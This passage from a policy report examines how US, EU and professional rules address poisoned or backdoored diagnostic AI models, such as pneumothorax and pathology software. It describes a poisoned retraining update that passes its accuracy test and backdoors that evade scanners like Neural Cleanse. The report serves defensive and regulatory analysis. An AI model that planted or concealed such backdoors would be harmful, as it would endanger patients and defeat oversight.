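A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the manufacturer can then make a covered change without a new marketing application. The plans are optional, and the FDA gives its advice on them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

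Suppose a plan allows a vendor to retrain its pneumothorax model every year, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays at 90% or higher. An attacker who poisoned the new training images could produce a model that met this condition, and the vendor would then send it to every customer without another FDA review.

The plans can still be useful. Without one, a vendor might delay an update that corrects a fault to avoid the work of a new submission. A plan can also commit the vendor to scanning each new version and testing it by scanner and site. Before buying a product with such a plan, a hospital should ask to see the list of permitted changes and the tests for each.

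### Reporting harm to patients

US device reporting rules apply to hospitals as well as manufacturers. Under Part 803 of the federal device regulations, a hospital that learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same time, or to the FDA if it does not know the manufacturer. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Part 806 requires them to report many corrections and recalls they make to reduce a risk to health.

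A hospital does not have to prove tampering before it reports. If the hospital group's model were a commercial product, the group would have to consider whether the model's error may have contributed to a death or serious injury in each case of missed pneumothorax found in its look-back. It should not wait for the forensic investigation to finish, because the 10-day reporting period starts when staff learn of the harm and its possible link to the device.

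These rules work only after someone connects an injury with the software. A radiologist who finds an overlooked pneumothorax may reasonably treat it as a human error, particularly if the model's result is no longer on the screen. Keeping that result with each study makes the connection easier to spot.

### European law

In the European Union, software that reads radiographs comes under the Medical Device Regulation, and software that reads pathology slides generally comes under a parallel regulation for in vitro diagnostics. Both regulations are already binding and require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security, and to specify the IT security that customers need. Neither mentions poisoned data or altered weights. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the device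 before sale and decides whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough.

The AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components, which clearly include the base network of a fine-tuned model. Of the laws described here, this one comes closest to requiring a search for backdoors, but "where appropriate" leaves room to argue about how much searching is enough.

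Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed its application to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A model already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply directly, so manufacturers should check for changes before planning around the 2028 date.

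The Act will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is rather short for investigating a backdoor, because a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not see that a trigger had first appeared a year earlier. The hospital group's log is small, so the group doesn't need to delete it to save storage.

### International and professional guidance

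Regulators from several countries are drafting a common description of good practice through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Their April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, calls for manufacturers to keep training data and model versions traceable. It lists a change in a third party's general-purpose model as a possible cause of worse performance. The draft is explicitly neither regulation nor guidance, so it is mainly useful for showing where national rules may be heading.

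The most practical advice for hospitals is in the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine in May 2026. It recommends keeping an inventory of every model in use, with its version, installation date, acceptance results, image-routing rules and monitoring data. Manufacturers should tell customers before they install a new version. The hospital should agree on its performance measures before testing a model on local images and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

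The parameter includes no test for tampering, and a version number alone would not reveal a swapped file. The parameter states that it does not set a legal standard of care. Courts may still consider it, because its footnote cites a judge's concurring opinion that professional guidelines can help determine what care a patient was owed.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, the US coalition whose 2025 guidance named model poisoning, issued further guides in April and June 2026 and is working on bills of materials for AI. Its advice is voluntary, but an agreed format for these bills would let hospitals ask every vendor for the same details about its base network.

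The table compares these texts by the evidence that would normally satisfy them.

| Requirement and status | Evidence normally accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US law) | Plan for handling flaws, patching process, software bill of materials | No stated duty to examine weights or training data |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance (final, advisory) | Threat model, signed updates, penetration test report | A backdoor in a file that the vendor itself signed |
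| FDA guidance on AI devices (draft, advisory) | Data checks, fuzz and penetration tests, results by subgroup | A trigger that is missing from the test images |
| Predetermined change control plan (optional) | List of planned changes and a test for each | A poisoned update that still meets its accuracy target |
| AAMI CR515 (voluntary) | Threat model that considers its 15 threats | Unclear how it fits existing design controls |
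| Parts 803 and 806 (US regulations) | Reports of injuries, malfunctions and corrections | Missed diagnoses that nobody links to the model |
| EU device regulations (law) | Technical file showing state-of-the-art security | No mention of poisoned data or altered weights |
| AI Act, Article 15 (law, from August 2028 for devices) | Documented measures against poisoned data and components | No fixed standard for how hard to look |
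| ACR-SIIM parameter (professional advice) | Version records, local acceptance results, monitoring | No file hash and no test for tampering |

### A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own use

Most of these rules assume that a manufacturer sells a product to a hospital, so it is less clear how they apply to the hospital group, which built its own model and does not sell it. The American College of Radiology counts locally developed models among those the FDA does not regulate. But the legal definition of a device depends on what the software is for, and none of the exclusions the Congressional Research Service describes applies simply because a hospital wrote the software. The group should get legal advice before it assumes that the FDA has no authority over its model.

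The FDA is unlikely to check the security of a home-built model. Section 524B applies only to those who make a premarket submission, which the group has not done, and Henry notes that the FDA does not typically inspect hospitals. Such a model may therefore go into use without any outside security review, even though it carries the same technical risks as a commercial one.

The American College of Radiology recommends extra oversight for such models. This could mean review by the hospital's research ethics board, more resources for monitoring, or closer attention from its lawyers. A governance group with at least one radiologist should decide whether to install the model, and its developers should not take part. For the hospital group, this would exclude the machine-learning lead, a useful safeguard because the custody record could not reveal a swap by that person.

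The group already has most of the documents the parameter recommends. It should add the file hash, e85c, next to the version number in its inventory, along with the base network's name and hash. It should also name the person who would act as the "manufacturer" after an incident, since there is no vendor to warn other users or produce a corrected version.

Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own device without a notified body if no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at an appropriate level of performance. The institution must also have a suitable quality system, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from its clinical use. Many companies sell software that detects pneumothorax, so a European hospital might struggle to justify building its own.

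The institution also may not transfer the device to another legal entity. If the hospital group were in Europe and its hospitals were separate legal entities, sharing the model between them could break this condition. Article 15 of the AI Act might not apply to an in-house model, because the Act generally treats a medical device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment.

A hospital that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, or retrains a vendor's authorised product, should agree in writing with the other company which of them is legally the manufacturer. The vendor's authorisation covers the version the vendor tested and probably would not extend to weights the hospital has changed.

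### Should regulators require adversarial testing?

Adversarial testing here means looking for backdoors and other planted faults before a model goes on sale. The best argument for requiring it is that buyers usually cannot do it themselves, because most scans need the model's weights and vendors rarely release them. A regulator can make access to the weights a condition of sale. Vendors also have little commercial reason to look for faults that ordinary validation will not reveal and customers cannot see.

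Leaving detection until after sale is risky too. The FDA cited the limits of monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software from review, and a backdoor that makes a model miss a few cases a year could escape monitoring indefinitely. A written rule might also be fairer to manufacturers, who now learn the FDA's expectations from its questions about their submissions.

Some backdoor scans need little computing time, which weakens the objection that they cost too much. Most of the expense would be staff time and building the clean and deliberately backdoored models needed to interpret a result. A large company could afford this, but a small one might struggle, especially if it had to repeat the work for every retrained version.

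The more serious objection is that the tests are not good enough. If regulators had required Neural Cleanse, every two-class model would have passed, with or without a backdoor. In published tests, the general-purpose scanners also missed most of the dormant backdoors. A manufacturer could meet the requirement honestly and learn almost nothing about whether its model had a backdoor. An attacker who knew the required test could design a backdoor to pass it.

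A scan that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would also produce about 145 false alarms if applied to all 1,450 authorised devices. Each could delay or suspend a product that helps patients while the manufacturer tried to prove that the model had no backdoor. Hospitals might also treat a pass as proof of safety and drop their own checks by scanner and site, which are more likely to find some triggers.

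Manufacturers and regulators disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers over AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders consider the FDA's existing authority adequate, while others want new approaches to monitoring devices after sale. Congress has asked the FDA to report what legal changes it would need for that monitoring. Testing for backdoors before sale may not need a new law, since section 524B already requires reasonable assurance that a device is secure.

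The arguments against requiring every manufacturer to pass one named scan seem convincing for now, but they are much weaker as arguments against any requirement at all. A manufacturer could at least state which attacks it tested for, which version of the weights it tested, and how often its method caught planted backdoors and wrongly flagged clean models. In its draft, the FDA already asks manufacturers to explain why their security tests suit the risks of the model. In the final version, the agency could require this explanation to cover backdoors in the base network and the training data. A manufacturer that had not looked for any would then have to say so before its product reached patients.
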